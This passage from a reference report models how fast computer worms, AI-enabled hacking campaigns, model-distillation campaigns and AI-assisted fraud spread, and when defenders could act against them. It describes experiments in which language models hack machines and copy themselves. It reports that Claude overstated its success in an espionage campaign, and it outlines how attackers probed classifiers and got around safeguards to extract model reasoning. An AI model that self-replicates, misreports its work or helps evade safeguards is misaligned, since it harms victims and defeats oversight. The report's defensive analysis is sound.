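- **Content filtering** rejects any traffic that contains the worm's code. One description of the code stops every copy, including copies on machines that nobody has identified yet.

In the simulations, every uninfected machine used the defence. Address blocking contained Code Red if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering contained it if the reaction time was under two hours.

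The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's scanning speed. At ten scans per second, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find a vulnerable one among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. If defenders block each infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Address blocking restores the recovery step of the SIR model, and R0 is the reaction time divided by 20 minutes.

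A two-hour reaction time gives an R0 of 6 and a final size of 99.7%, which agrees with the simulations, where the worm infected essentially every machine. Moore and colleagues add that any reaction time over 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect all vulnerable machines. The final-size equation gives a less drastic answer for reaction times just over the limit. At 30 minutes R0 is 1.5, and the worm would stop after infecting about 58%. (These are this reference's own calculations.)

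Content filtering allows defenders more time than address blocking because a single description of the worm is enough to block every copy. The worm spreads unchecked until filtering starts, and then it stops spreading completely. However, a worm could rewrite its code with every copy. Defenders would then need a new description each time, and filtering would be no better than address blocking.

Both time limits shrink as worms scan faster. To keep infections to 10% for a worm that sends 100 scans per second, address blocking has to start within three minutes, or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 scans per second, even content filtering has to start within two minutes. Slammer had fewer potential victims than Code Red but scanned much faster, so it is close to the two-minute case (this reference's calculation, assuming 75,000 vulnerable machines).

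### Gaps in the defence

No defence covers the whole internet, so Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage. They used a map of the connections between 11,582 networks on the day Code Red spread, and placed on it the machines the worm had infected. They tested content filtering with a two-hour reaction time, which had worked almost perfectly with full coverage.

When 75% of customer networks filtered their traffic, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the machines within 24 hours. When the 20 largest internet providers filtered theirs, it infected fewer than half of the machines, and when the 40 largest did, it infected under 5%. Filtering by large providers is more effective because they also carry traffic between other networks. The ten largest handled almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

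Faster worms could spread widely through small gaps in the filtering. With the 100 largest providers filtering, a worm that sent 100 scans per second infected at least 18% of machines, even if the filters reacted in less than a second. The filters left about 1% of routes between machines open. A worm confined to 1% of its routes spreads at roughly 1% of its normal rate, so this worm would double about every two hours instead of every minute and a half. That allows about 11 doublings in a day (this reference's calculation).

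Moore and colleagues conclude that a useful defence has to detect the worm and respond automatically, within minutes, on nearly all internet paths. They doubt that anyone could build one soon, and they leave open how it would recognize a new worm.

### A growth trigger for worms

Zou and colleagues addressed that problem with what is probably the clearest example of a growth trigger. Earlier systems usually raised an alarm when suspicious traffic exceeded a set level. Such traffic is erratic, so these systems produced many false alarms. Zou and colleagues proposed "detecting the trend, not the rate" (the amount of traffic), because a worm's early traffic grows by a constant percentage, unlike a burst of ordinary noise.

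The monitoring system watches about a million unused internet addresses, or one in 4,096 of all addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so traffic sent there comes from worms, other scanning or mistakes. Its monitors send their counts to a warning centre every minute, or every second for a worm as fast as Slammer.

The alarm has two stages. First, the number of scans must exceed a threshold, set at twice the usual background level, for three intervals in a row. This starts a Kalman filter, a method for updating an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. The filter assumes that the number of infected machines follows the SI model in discrete steps:

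I(t) = (1 + β)I(t − 1) − βI(t − 1)²/N

where N is the number of vulnerable machines and β is now measured per interval. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the real one and corrects its estimate of β by part of the error. If the estimate settles around a positive value, the centre declares a worm. If it keeps wandering or settles around zero, the centre treats the traffic as noise.

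The method is therefore a version of the combined rule suggested in the first section.

In a simulated Code Red outbreak that started from ten machines, the count stage was complete after 128 minutes. The growth estimate stabilized between minute 199, when the worm had infected 1% of vulnerable machines, and minute 223, when it had infected 2%. The filter performed about as well across 100 simulated outbreaks, although the worm took from 200 to 258 minutes to reach 2%. The filter also worked when Code Red started with 1,000 infected machines. In the Slammer simulation, the worm reached 1% after 45 seconds, and the estimate had stabilized by then.

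The table shows how much time such a warning leaves. Its figures were calculated for this report from the SI model, using the speeds in Zou and colleagues' simulations and ignoring congestion.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial doubling time | 23 minutes | 7 seconds |
| From 1% to 10% infected | 80 minutes | 26 seconds |
| From 1% to 50% infected | 153 minutes | 49 seconds |
| From 1% to 90% infected | 226 minutes | 73 seconds |

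A well-prepared team might install a filter by hand within 80 minutes of the alarm, but only an automatic response could be fast enough against Slammer.

Waiting to confirm growth also gave the worm time to spread. It had infected about 450 machines, or 0.13% (this reference's calculation), when the count stage was complete, and eight to sixteen times as many by the time the growth estimate stabilized. If a false alarm does little harm, as with a narrow filter on one kind of traffic, it may be better to act on the count and use the growth estimate to decide whether to keep the restriction.

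The growth estimate works this early because worms produce unusually good data. A machine infected with Code Red sends about 358 scans a minute, so the monitors receive one from it about every 11 minutes, whereas a scam victim reports once, if at all. The scans also arrive almost instantly, and the share detected stays constant because it depends only on how many addresses are monitored.

Random scanning even lets the system estimate the size of the susceptible pool, which growth alone normally can't reveal. If each infected machine sends η scans per interval, β equals η multiplied by the share of all internet addresses that are vulnerable. Rearranging gives

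N = 2³²β/η

since there are 2³² addresses. For Code Red, with β of 0.03 and η of 358 per minute, N is about 360,000. Monitors at the exits of infected networks can measure η directly.

### Can monitoring be both fast and reliable?

Zou and colleagues didn't show how often their system would raise false alarms in real traffic. They simulated noise by scaling up records of a single network to a million addresses, and assumed the same noise for Slammer. Rohloff and Başar, in *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, criticize them for not examining how false alarms depend on the speed of detection, and argue that no system that monitors only local addresses can detect such worms both quickly and with few false alarms.

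To support this, Rohloff and Başar used a sequential probability ratio test. After each scan, the test updates the ratio of the likelihood of the observed traffic if a worm is spreading to its likelihood if there is only noise. It raises the alarm when this ratio is high enough. For given error rates, no other test needs fewer observations on average. They also gave the test the exact characteristics of the worm and the noise, which a real defender wouldn't know.

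Even so, the test could reliably detect Code Red before it had infected 10% of vulnerable machines only with a false alarm rate of around 10% or more. For Slammer, the false alarm rate could be very low if detection could wait until 14% were infected, but that is late for a worm that doubles in seconds. Slammer was easier to distinguish from noise because a faster worm changes the traffic more abruptly.

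The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because Rohloff and Başar's worked examples monitor only 15 addresses. With 10% of machines infected, Code Red would send those addresses about one scan an hour. Background traffic would send about 75, and that number would vary by about nine from hour to hour by chance. A million monitored addresses would receive about 87,000 scans an hour from the worm, while the background would vary by only about 2,300. These figures are this report's calculations from Rohloff and Başar's assumptions, including that background scans arrive independently. Real background traffic comes in bursts, so the advantage of monitoring more addresses would be smaller, but the objection still applies mainly to a single small network relying on its own data.

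Zou and colleagues proposed pooling data from many networks. A 2005 journal article on the same approach, *The monitoring and early detection of Internet worms*, describes it as robust to background noise. It adds that monitored addresses should be spread as widely as possible, because some worms, such as Blaster, scan addresses in sequence and could miss a monitor that watches only one block. Rohloff and Başar note that similar tests have identified infected machines within a local network. That task is easier because an infected machine sends many scans that are visible on its own network.

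### Worms in software packages

Recent worms can spread without scanning the internet, in which case monitors on unused addresses would not detect them. Shai-Hulud, for example, spreads through npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. When someone installs an infected package, the worm steals their passwords and access keys, then adds itself to other packages they can publish.

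A second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, spread in November 2025. Attackers began uploading infected packages on a Friday, and a researcher at Aikido Security discovered them late on Sunday, CyberScoop reported. The worm infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than 24 hours. IT Pro cited an estimate by the security company Wiz that the attack was "accelerating at around 1,000 new repos every 30 minutes". That figure is a rate of new cases, so it doesn't show whether the outbreak was accelerating. It also counts places where stolen data appeared, which may not match the number of infected machines.

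Responses took hours. The last infected package that Datadog Security Labs observed appeared at 6 p.m. UTC on Monday, the day after the discovery, and the lack of later ones suggests that npm may have started blocking them. The software company Postman had 17 infected packages and took about six hours to remove them all, according to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*.

At another company, Trigger.dev, an engineer installed an infected package at about 20:27 UTC on the Monday, more than two hours after the last upload that Datadog saw. The company noticed the intrusion 19 hours later, during a destructive attack on its code, and revoked the attacker's access within about four minutes. Almost all of the delay came from detection, so revoking access faster would have helped very little.

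In 2026, infected packages could appear much faster than anyone could review them. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack*. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such worms as ordinary.

Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the worm, which had apparently been contained, reappeared in four package releases in September after a 111-day gap. Researchers had already documented this version of its code, yet npm's malware scanning missed it, which shows that content filtering can fail even against code that defenders have seen before.

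### Worms that use AI models

Published measurements of AI-driven worms come from controlled experiments. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack on each machine. They released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, and it took about five days to reach half the network.

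That is far slower than Code Red, because each target requires hundreds of calls to the model. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders more time but expect the advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve. The conditions favoured the worm because every machine had at least one deliberate weakness, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and any machine could reach any other. The worm's copies also shared a pool of processors, which may have made it faster than it would be using only the machines it infected.

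The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly. When growth is linear, the proportional growth rate falls from the start, so a detector that requires a stable rate, like Zou and colleagues' filter, might never raise the alarm. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether the worm would spread exponentially in a larger one.

Individual copies can spread faster. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a model on a computer in Canada one instruction. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine.

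The targets were easy and undefended. Each copy also had only one machine to attack, so the time per machine isn't a doubling time. In separate tests on a single target, the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy in only 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was installing a copy of another model because it had no access to its own weights.

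Both experiments used models that anyone can download and run, so no company could have stopped these worms by suspending access, as it might when people run a hacking campaign through its own model. Defenders would have to act on the networks instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that isolating infected machines, dividing networks into separate parts, revoking stolen credentials and fixing flaws would interrupt the spread of Guan and colleagues' worm. Cleaning machines without fixing their flaws would not be enough, because surviving copies can reinfect them.

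## AI-enabled hacking campaigns of 2025 and 2026

When hackers work through an AI company's servers, the company can read their requests, close their accounts or suspend the model for everybody. AI companies have described several such campaigns since late 2025. Some models also broke into real systems during companies' own tests in 2026, but no customer was misusing them. The epidemic results apply to a hacking campaign only if it spreads like an infection, with each victim or account leading to others. If a campaign grows because its operator adds staff, accounts or computing power, its past growth is a poor guide to its future growth.

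The table shows what the companies have published about the timing of three campaigns. The dates for the espionage campaign come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the hacktivist, a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties, media and think tanks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives that report's publication date.

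OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describe the third campaign. Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. Doing so without permission is a misuse of access rather than hacking, but this campaign shows most clearly how a company watched misuse spread across accounts.

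| | Espionage | Hacktivist | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activity | Not published | Spring 2026 | First week of July 2026 |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not published | 1 July (low-level activity), 24–25 July (surge) |
| Accounts banned | Over the next ten days | Not published | By 28 July |
| Victims told | During the investigation | Not published | OpenAI itself was the target |
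| Public disclosure | November 2025 | 10 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 |

Only the distillation campaign has enough dated figures for even a rough growth estimate.

### The espionage campaign

A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

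The campaign reached new targets only when its operators entered new names. Anthropic doesn't report that any break-in led to another organization. It also gives no daily counts, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from its account. Even with those counts, the rate would measure how fast the operators worked through a list.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operators spent five to twenty minutes. By this reference's own calculation, a single chain of work at that pace could get through 24 to 80 targets in ten days, the length of Anthropic's investigation. Waiting to understand the whole campaign before acting could therefore have allowed one of this size to finish. Anthropic instead banned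 accounts as it found them.

The bans could not undo break-ins that had already succeeded. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to victims' systems to other teams for longer operations, and suspending Claude at that stage wouldn't have removed those teams either.

### Stolen keys, shared suppliers and copied methods

Anthropic gave larger totals but few dates for the hacking cases it disclosed in 2026. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, and a Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50. The hacktivist kept a list of 42 targets and broke into at least 14. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

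That last figure fits very different growth curves, so it doesn't establish a rate of spread. The attacker may have hit seven or eight companies each day, or started with one and doubled the total about every 20 hours. Anthropic says the attacker found one method that worked and repeated it against all 30 with small changes. This suggests that one operator was going through a list, although the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

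Some of these campaigns came closer to spreading like a computer worm, because the attackers used API keys stolen from one victim to attack others. An API key is a code that lets a program use an AI model and charges the use to the key's owner. After stealing a key, the attackers often switched their own work to it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company.

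This would grow like an outbreak only if the keys stolen from each victim led, on average, to more than one further victim with usable keys. Anthropic doesn't publish how many keys the attackers stole or how many break-ins each key made possible, so there is no way to estimate that average. The attackers already had access to Claude before they stole the keys. The stolen keys saved them money and hid their identity, but some later attacks would probably have happened anyway.

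Other attacks hit many victims at once. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations. In such attacks, the number of victims jumps and then stops rising, unless the attackers use the tokens for another round. A trigger based on growth rate would respond only after the attackers had taken the data.

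The largely autonomous method behind the 2025 espionage campaign may have spread more widely than anything else. According to Anthropic, it had reached every class of attacker the company investigated by September 2026, but Anthropic found no connection between the cases. Some of the attackers used PentAGI, a publicly available framework that automates much of a hacking operation, so they may have picked up the method from a common source rather than from one another.

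Nobody has published a count of attackers using the method over time. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so comparing case counts across its reports would not give a growth rate. A suspension also cannot withdraw a framework that anyone can already download.

### An estimate from the distillation campaign

The distillation campaign tried to extract a model's "protected reasoning", the internal record of how it works through a task. According to Johnson, OpenAI saw low-level activity on 1 July 2026, which then gradually increased. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts fitting the pattern, from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

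By this reference's own estimate, the number of accounts doubled every 1.6 to 2.1 days at the end of the campaign, if both user counts measure the same thing. The estimate may be unreliable because the 4,000 users were active during two specific days, while the 15,000 may include everyone investigators had identified so far. Linking old accounts to the campaign would raise that total even if no new ones appeared. OpenAI also says it is unclear whether all the activity was related, so the figures may combine several operators.

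Even a correct estimate wouldn't show that the growth was contagious, because misuse of one account doesn't lead to misuse of another. Johnson reports that, according to Google and other security companies, Chinese AI companies buy thousands of accounts on black or grey markets. Someone who already has 11,000 spare accounts can start using them all at once.

The early figures point weakly in the same direction. If accounts had doubled at least every 2.1 days throughout July, the campaign would have started with no more than about two accounts on 1 July. With 100 accounts that day, the average doubling time up to the surge would have been 4.4 days. Unless the campaign started almost from nothing, then, its growth accelerated. In an SIR outbreak without intervention, growth only slows down. (These calculations are again this reference's own and depend on comparable counts.)

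The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. The table compares the surge at OpenAI with campaigns that Anthropic attributes to three Chinese AI companies. The last column is this reference's own calculation.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge at OpenAI | 4,000 | 16,000 in two days | 2 |
| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 6 |
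| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | Almost 3 million in one day | 850 |

An alarm set at 4,000 accounts would have missed Zhipu's campaign, and one set at 100,000 requests a day would have missed both the surge at OpenAI and Moonshot's traffic.

The growth rate would have been little help in detecting Alibaba's campaign, the largest of its kind that Anthropic has measured. The campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and averaged about 1.6 million a day. The daily peak was less than twice that average, so for much of the period the campaign was probably large without growing quickly.

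Methods spread in these campaigns too. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted Claude's reasoning by carrying protected data from one conversation into another, and the attackers got around OpenAI's protections the same way. OpenAI says individuals working for Moonshot were behind a core part of the campaign against OpenAI, though Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence. OpenAI has warned other companies that their models have the same weakness. Such a warning may prevent more misuse than a suspension because it can reach companies the attackers haven't tried yet.

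### What an AI company can and cannot see

An AI company can observe each request on its own service as it arrives, whereas a health agency learns of an infection only after someone falls ill, takes a test and has the result reported. In epidemiological terms, the reporting fraction for requests is close to 100% and the reporting lag is close to zero.

Recognizing misuse among those requests takes longer. The espionage group divided its work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and claimed to be testing its clients' security. This worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually gave it away. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the similar example of a prompt for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Evidence of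 misuse therefore builds up as a campaign grows, and a small campaign can pass for ordinary use.

Once a company recognizes the pattern, it can search its records for earlier examples and reconstruct how the campaign began. Health agencies can rarely do this so completely. OpenAI's date for the first activity may come from such a search. Johnson writes that the company "first spotted" the activity on 1 July, but OpenAI's phrase "earliest observed activity" does not establish when anyone noticed it. This matters for a trigger because staff had almost four weeks to respond if they recognized the campaign on 1 July, but stopped it within three or four days if the surge revealed it.

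Companies don't keep every request, however. Anthropic says that some researchers linked to foreign states abused its zero-data-retention arrangements, under which it doesn't store what customers send. Requests made with stolen keys are also a problem because they appear to come from a legitimate customer. The hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

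The company also sees little of the harm. In the espionage campaign, Claude often exaggerated its success and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords or keys that didn't work. A victim count based on its messages would have been too high, and Anthropic had to validate the break-ins separately. Anthropic says it can't see influence operations once they go live, and it then relies on outside research and data from other platforms. The first sign of misuse can also come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

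A company also can't see activity on other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly seemed to use several models for one operation. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in campaigns dating back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. If half of a campaign moves to another model, the first company's count falls by half, and the company could easily conclude that its restriction worked even though the harm may continue as before.

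### Bans and classifiers instead of suspension

The companies responded mainly by banning accounts and improving their classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of misuse. Bans resemble address blocking, one of the two defences that Moore and colleagues simulated for Code Red, because they deal with one account at a time. Classifiers resemble the other defence, content filtering, because they cover every account at once.

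Attackers can test classifiers, as they can content filters, until they find techniques that work. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Bans had a similar problem. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to an organization so it can act against them together. OpenAI also bans whole networks, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's campaign against distillation. The number of weekly removals rose noticeably in the summer of 2026.

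Other measures made particular kinds of misuse harder. OpenAI fixed the bug that let users decrypt data from one conversation in another. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes such measures as layers, in which model training and safeguards protect individual requests and investigators look for coordinated campaigns.

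According to Anthropic's 2025 account, the company releases models that can be misused in this way because the same abilities help defenders. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. The account doesn't discuss suspending Claude, which would have taken that help away from customers' security teams while the attacks continued.

The espionage campaign had about 30 targets, and Anthropic could ban the accounts responsible without affecting other users, so it seems to have had no reason to wait for more cases.

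A suspension might also have had to cover almost all of Anthropic's models. The hacking cases disclosed in September 2026 involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Suspending only Fable and Mythos would have stopped none of these operations, and suspending a single older model would have left the attackers with several others.

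They could also have gone to a competitor. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected it without restricting anyone's access, but they also pushed the campaign to other models.

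Fast enough blocking could have ended a contagious outbreak such as Code Red, but faster bans alone can't end a campaign that grows through newly bought accounts. The number of accounts in use levels off at the number added per day multiplied by the average number of days before a ban. If the increase at OpenAI was real, the operators added around 3,000 accounts a day. At that rate, banning accounts after one day would leave about 3,000 in use, and banning them after six hours would leave about 750 (this reference's own calculation). To reduce the number further, a company has to make new accounts harder to get. OpenAI tightened its signup controls after the campaign.

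## AI-enabled fraud and its slow reports

Fraudsters, like hackers, can expand a campaign by adding resources. But fraud usually has far more victims than hacking, most of them never report it, and some don't realize for months that they have lost money. A company deciding when to suspend access would therefore get much worse data from counting victims than from its own records of requests.

### Offenders copy the method, but victims rarely pass it on

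AI mostly improves scams that already existed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes criminals using chatbots to write emails that sound like a company's chief executive, and cloning voices to imitate a relative in distress. Scammers use fake videos of celebrities to promote investments on social media and in video calls. They can generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), two fraud-detection companies add that criminals use deepfakes to open bank accounts.

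Such a scam grows as offenders take up the method and then use it on as many targets as they can reach. They may buy a tool, copy another group or work the method out themselves. Adoption can be contagious because offenders learn from one another, but victims usually don't spread the scam, since sending money to a cloned voice doesn't expose anyone else to it.

The scam in the earlier examples, which spreads through its victims, is therefore an exception. It resembles cases in which criminals hijack an account and write to the owner's friends. Victims can also fall for a second scam, so they don't become immune like recovered people in the SIR model. In 2025 the FBI received more than 10,000 complaints about "recovery scams", which offer to retrieve money lost to an earlier fraud.

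### The Bass model of adoption

For the first process, a better starting point is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new products. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review it and its many extensions. If F is the share of potential adopters who have adopted so far, then

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

Here p is the rate at which people adopt independently, and q measures how strongly they imitate those who already have. The market size, M, is the number of people who will ever adopt, so MF have adopted at any moment. *Disappearing errors in a conversion model* (2020) points out that when p is zero, this is the logistic model of infection (the SI model from the section on worms).

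The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to F is q − p − 2qF. Setting it to zero shows that adoption is fastest when

F = 1/2 − p/(2q)

Suppose that 1,000 fraud groups could use a new voice-cloning method, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 per week. Adoption starts at 10 groups a week. It peaks after (ln(q) − ln(p))/(p + q) weeks, which is nine weeks, when 49% of the groups use the method and another 105 are taking it up each week. As in the epidemic models, the growth rate of new adoptions is highest at the start. (The figures in this example are this reference's own calculations.)

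In the SIR example with R0 = 2, new cases peaked earlier, when 36% of the population had been infected, and a fifth of the population escaped infection. In the Bass model every potential adopter eventually adopts, so, as with the worms, there is no overshoot to prevent. Arresting every current user would not end the spread, because other groups would still discover the method independently.

If each group defrauds 100 people a week, the number of new victims per week rises fastest in week nine, then more slowly until it levels off near 100,000. Because the weekly number never peaks and falls, a suspension can't be timed to a peak. By week 18, the groups have defrauded about 880,000 people.

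*Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the model that multiplies the rate of adoption by a factor for outside events, such as policy measures. A suspension that stopped all adoption would set this factor to zero. If it also stopped the groups already using the method, the campaign would pause and then resume where it left off. A four-week suspension would reduce the number of victims by week 18 to about 500,000, whenever it started, as long as it ended by then.

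The start date matters if the suspension stops only one of the two processes. If existing users can carry on with saved voices and scripts, an early suspension is better because it keeps the number of users low. A late one is better if groups keep learning the method but can't use it during the suspension, because it then stops more groups from using it.

A trigger set at half the market size, M, would also require estimating M. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) shows that when adoption depends almost entirely on imitation, nobody can learn M from the data until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed.

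### What the official figures count

The table gives the latest annual figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. The FTC published its figures in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), and the FBI's complaint total for 2024 comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

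| | Reports in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Losses in 2025 | AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 1.01 million complaints | +17% | $20.9 billion | 22,364 complaints mention AI, with losses of $893 million |
| FTC | 3 million fraud reports | About +15% | $15.9 billion | No separate figure |
| UK Finance | 4.06 million cases | +11% | £1.28 billion | No separate figure |

The totals aren't comparable. The FBI's total includes cybercrime other than fraud, and the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI, so adding the two would count some victims twice. UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account as a case, and 93% of its cases are card fraud.

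The FBI introduced its AI label in 2025, so growth can't be calculated from earlier figures. The label applies to any complaint that refers to AI, which could include a fake investment in an AI company even if the criminals wrote every message themselves. It misses victims who never noticed that a voice or conversation was artificial. Investment scams account for 71% of labeled losses, but only 7% of all investment scam losses have the label. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. The label also doesn't identify which AI model was used, and a company would need to know that before suspending a model.

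British losses to the scams most closely associated with voice cloning fell in 2025, by 18% for criminals posing as police or bank staff and by 53% for criminals posing as a company's chief executive. UK Finance thinks public warnings probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% from 2024. AI may have contributed to that rise, but the figures can't show by how much.

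Estimates of growth also depend on which agency counts the reports. Complaints to the FBI about criminals posing as government officials rose by 87% in 2025. The FTC's count of similar scams rose by 40%, partly because of fake messages about unpaid road tolls, according to an FTC notice that the Hays Post (2026) republished. Even at 87% a year, complaints take about 13 months to double. Annual totals can't show that a campaign is doubling every few days.

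### From loss to published figure

The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private consumer organization). If a scam doubles every three days, this underreporting alone delays a count trigger by about 13 days, according to the delay formula (this reference's own calculation).

A company could lower its trigger to compensate for underreporting, but the fraction reported is very uncertain. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024. The FTC estimates their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, so between 3% and 24% of the money lost appears in reports. That eightfold range equals three doublings, so even a corrected trigger could be off by nine days.

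The uncertainty is even greater for AI-enabled fraud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. That is about 7.1 times the figure in FBI complaints, the same ratio as for all online crime. The report therefore seems to assume that victims of AI-enabled fraud recognize the AI and report the fraud as often as victims of other online crimes report those crimes.

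Victims who do report may take a long time to discover the fraud. UK Finance records a loss only when a bank has confirmed it, and says victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realize what happened. Many of the cases it logged in 2025 therefore began earlier. In an operation against cryptocurrency investment scams, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being defrauded. A rise in reports of these scams may reflect how many people the criminals recruited months before.

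Publication adds further delay. The FBI released its figures for 2025 on 6 April 2026, between three and 15 months after it received the complaints. Payment Expert (2026) reported UK Finance's figures on 15 June, between five and 17 months after banks logged the cases. Open Banking (2026), which covers one type of British payment, is faster. Its June edition includes figures for January to March.

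No American agency has a complete count of scam victims, no matter how long it waits for reports. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, told Congress that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, largely independently, without a common definition of scams or a single estimate of the number of victims. The Government Accountability Office, where Bagdoyan works, has recommended developing both, but the FBI disagreed.

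Banks and online platforms get their information much sooner. British banks share an online system that lets a bank open a case as soon as it learns of a fraud and alert the bank that received the money. Mobile networks also send banks live signals that a customer may be talking to a scammer. When a British customer is tricked into making a payment, the fraud starts online in about two-thirds of cases, so a platform may be able to see the first approach before a bank sees any payment. In one trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

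These early signals measure something different from confirmed cases. BioCatch, one of the companies behind the foreword, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases of customers being tricked into payments rose by only 7% across UK Finance's members. Better prevention, late reports or differences between the institutions could explain part of the gap. A growth trigger would give very different results depending on which series it used.

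### One bank account in March and April 2025

Fast reporting matters because banks can recover a transfer only while the money is still in an account that can be frozen. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds, and follows the money to a second account if it has moved. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to steal, or 58%. The number of incidents was under 0.4% of the number of complaints the FBI received, so the success rate probably doesn't apply to fraud in general.

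One of its cases shows how much a single early report can achieve. The FBI doesn't say whether the criminals used AI.

In March 2025, an older person in Missouri was buying a property and received an email that appeared to come from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to an account the criminals had chosen. After a complaint to the FBI, an FBI team contacted the banks, confirmed that they had frozen the money, and learned that other victims had sent money to the same account. The account's owner was also a victim. Scammers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, and the team asked its partners there for help.

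In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the March freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and contacted the sending bank, which found that the payment instructions were fraudulent and recalled the money.

One complaint was enough to justify the freeze, without a growth rate estimate or more cases. The later payment was more than four times as large as the first. A rule requiring several reports might have left the account open in April.

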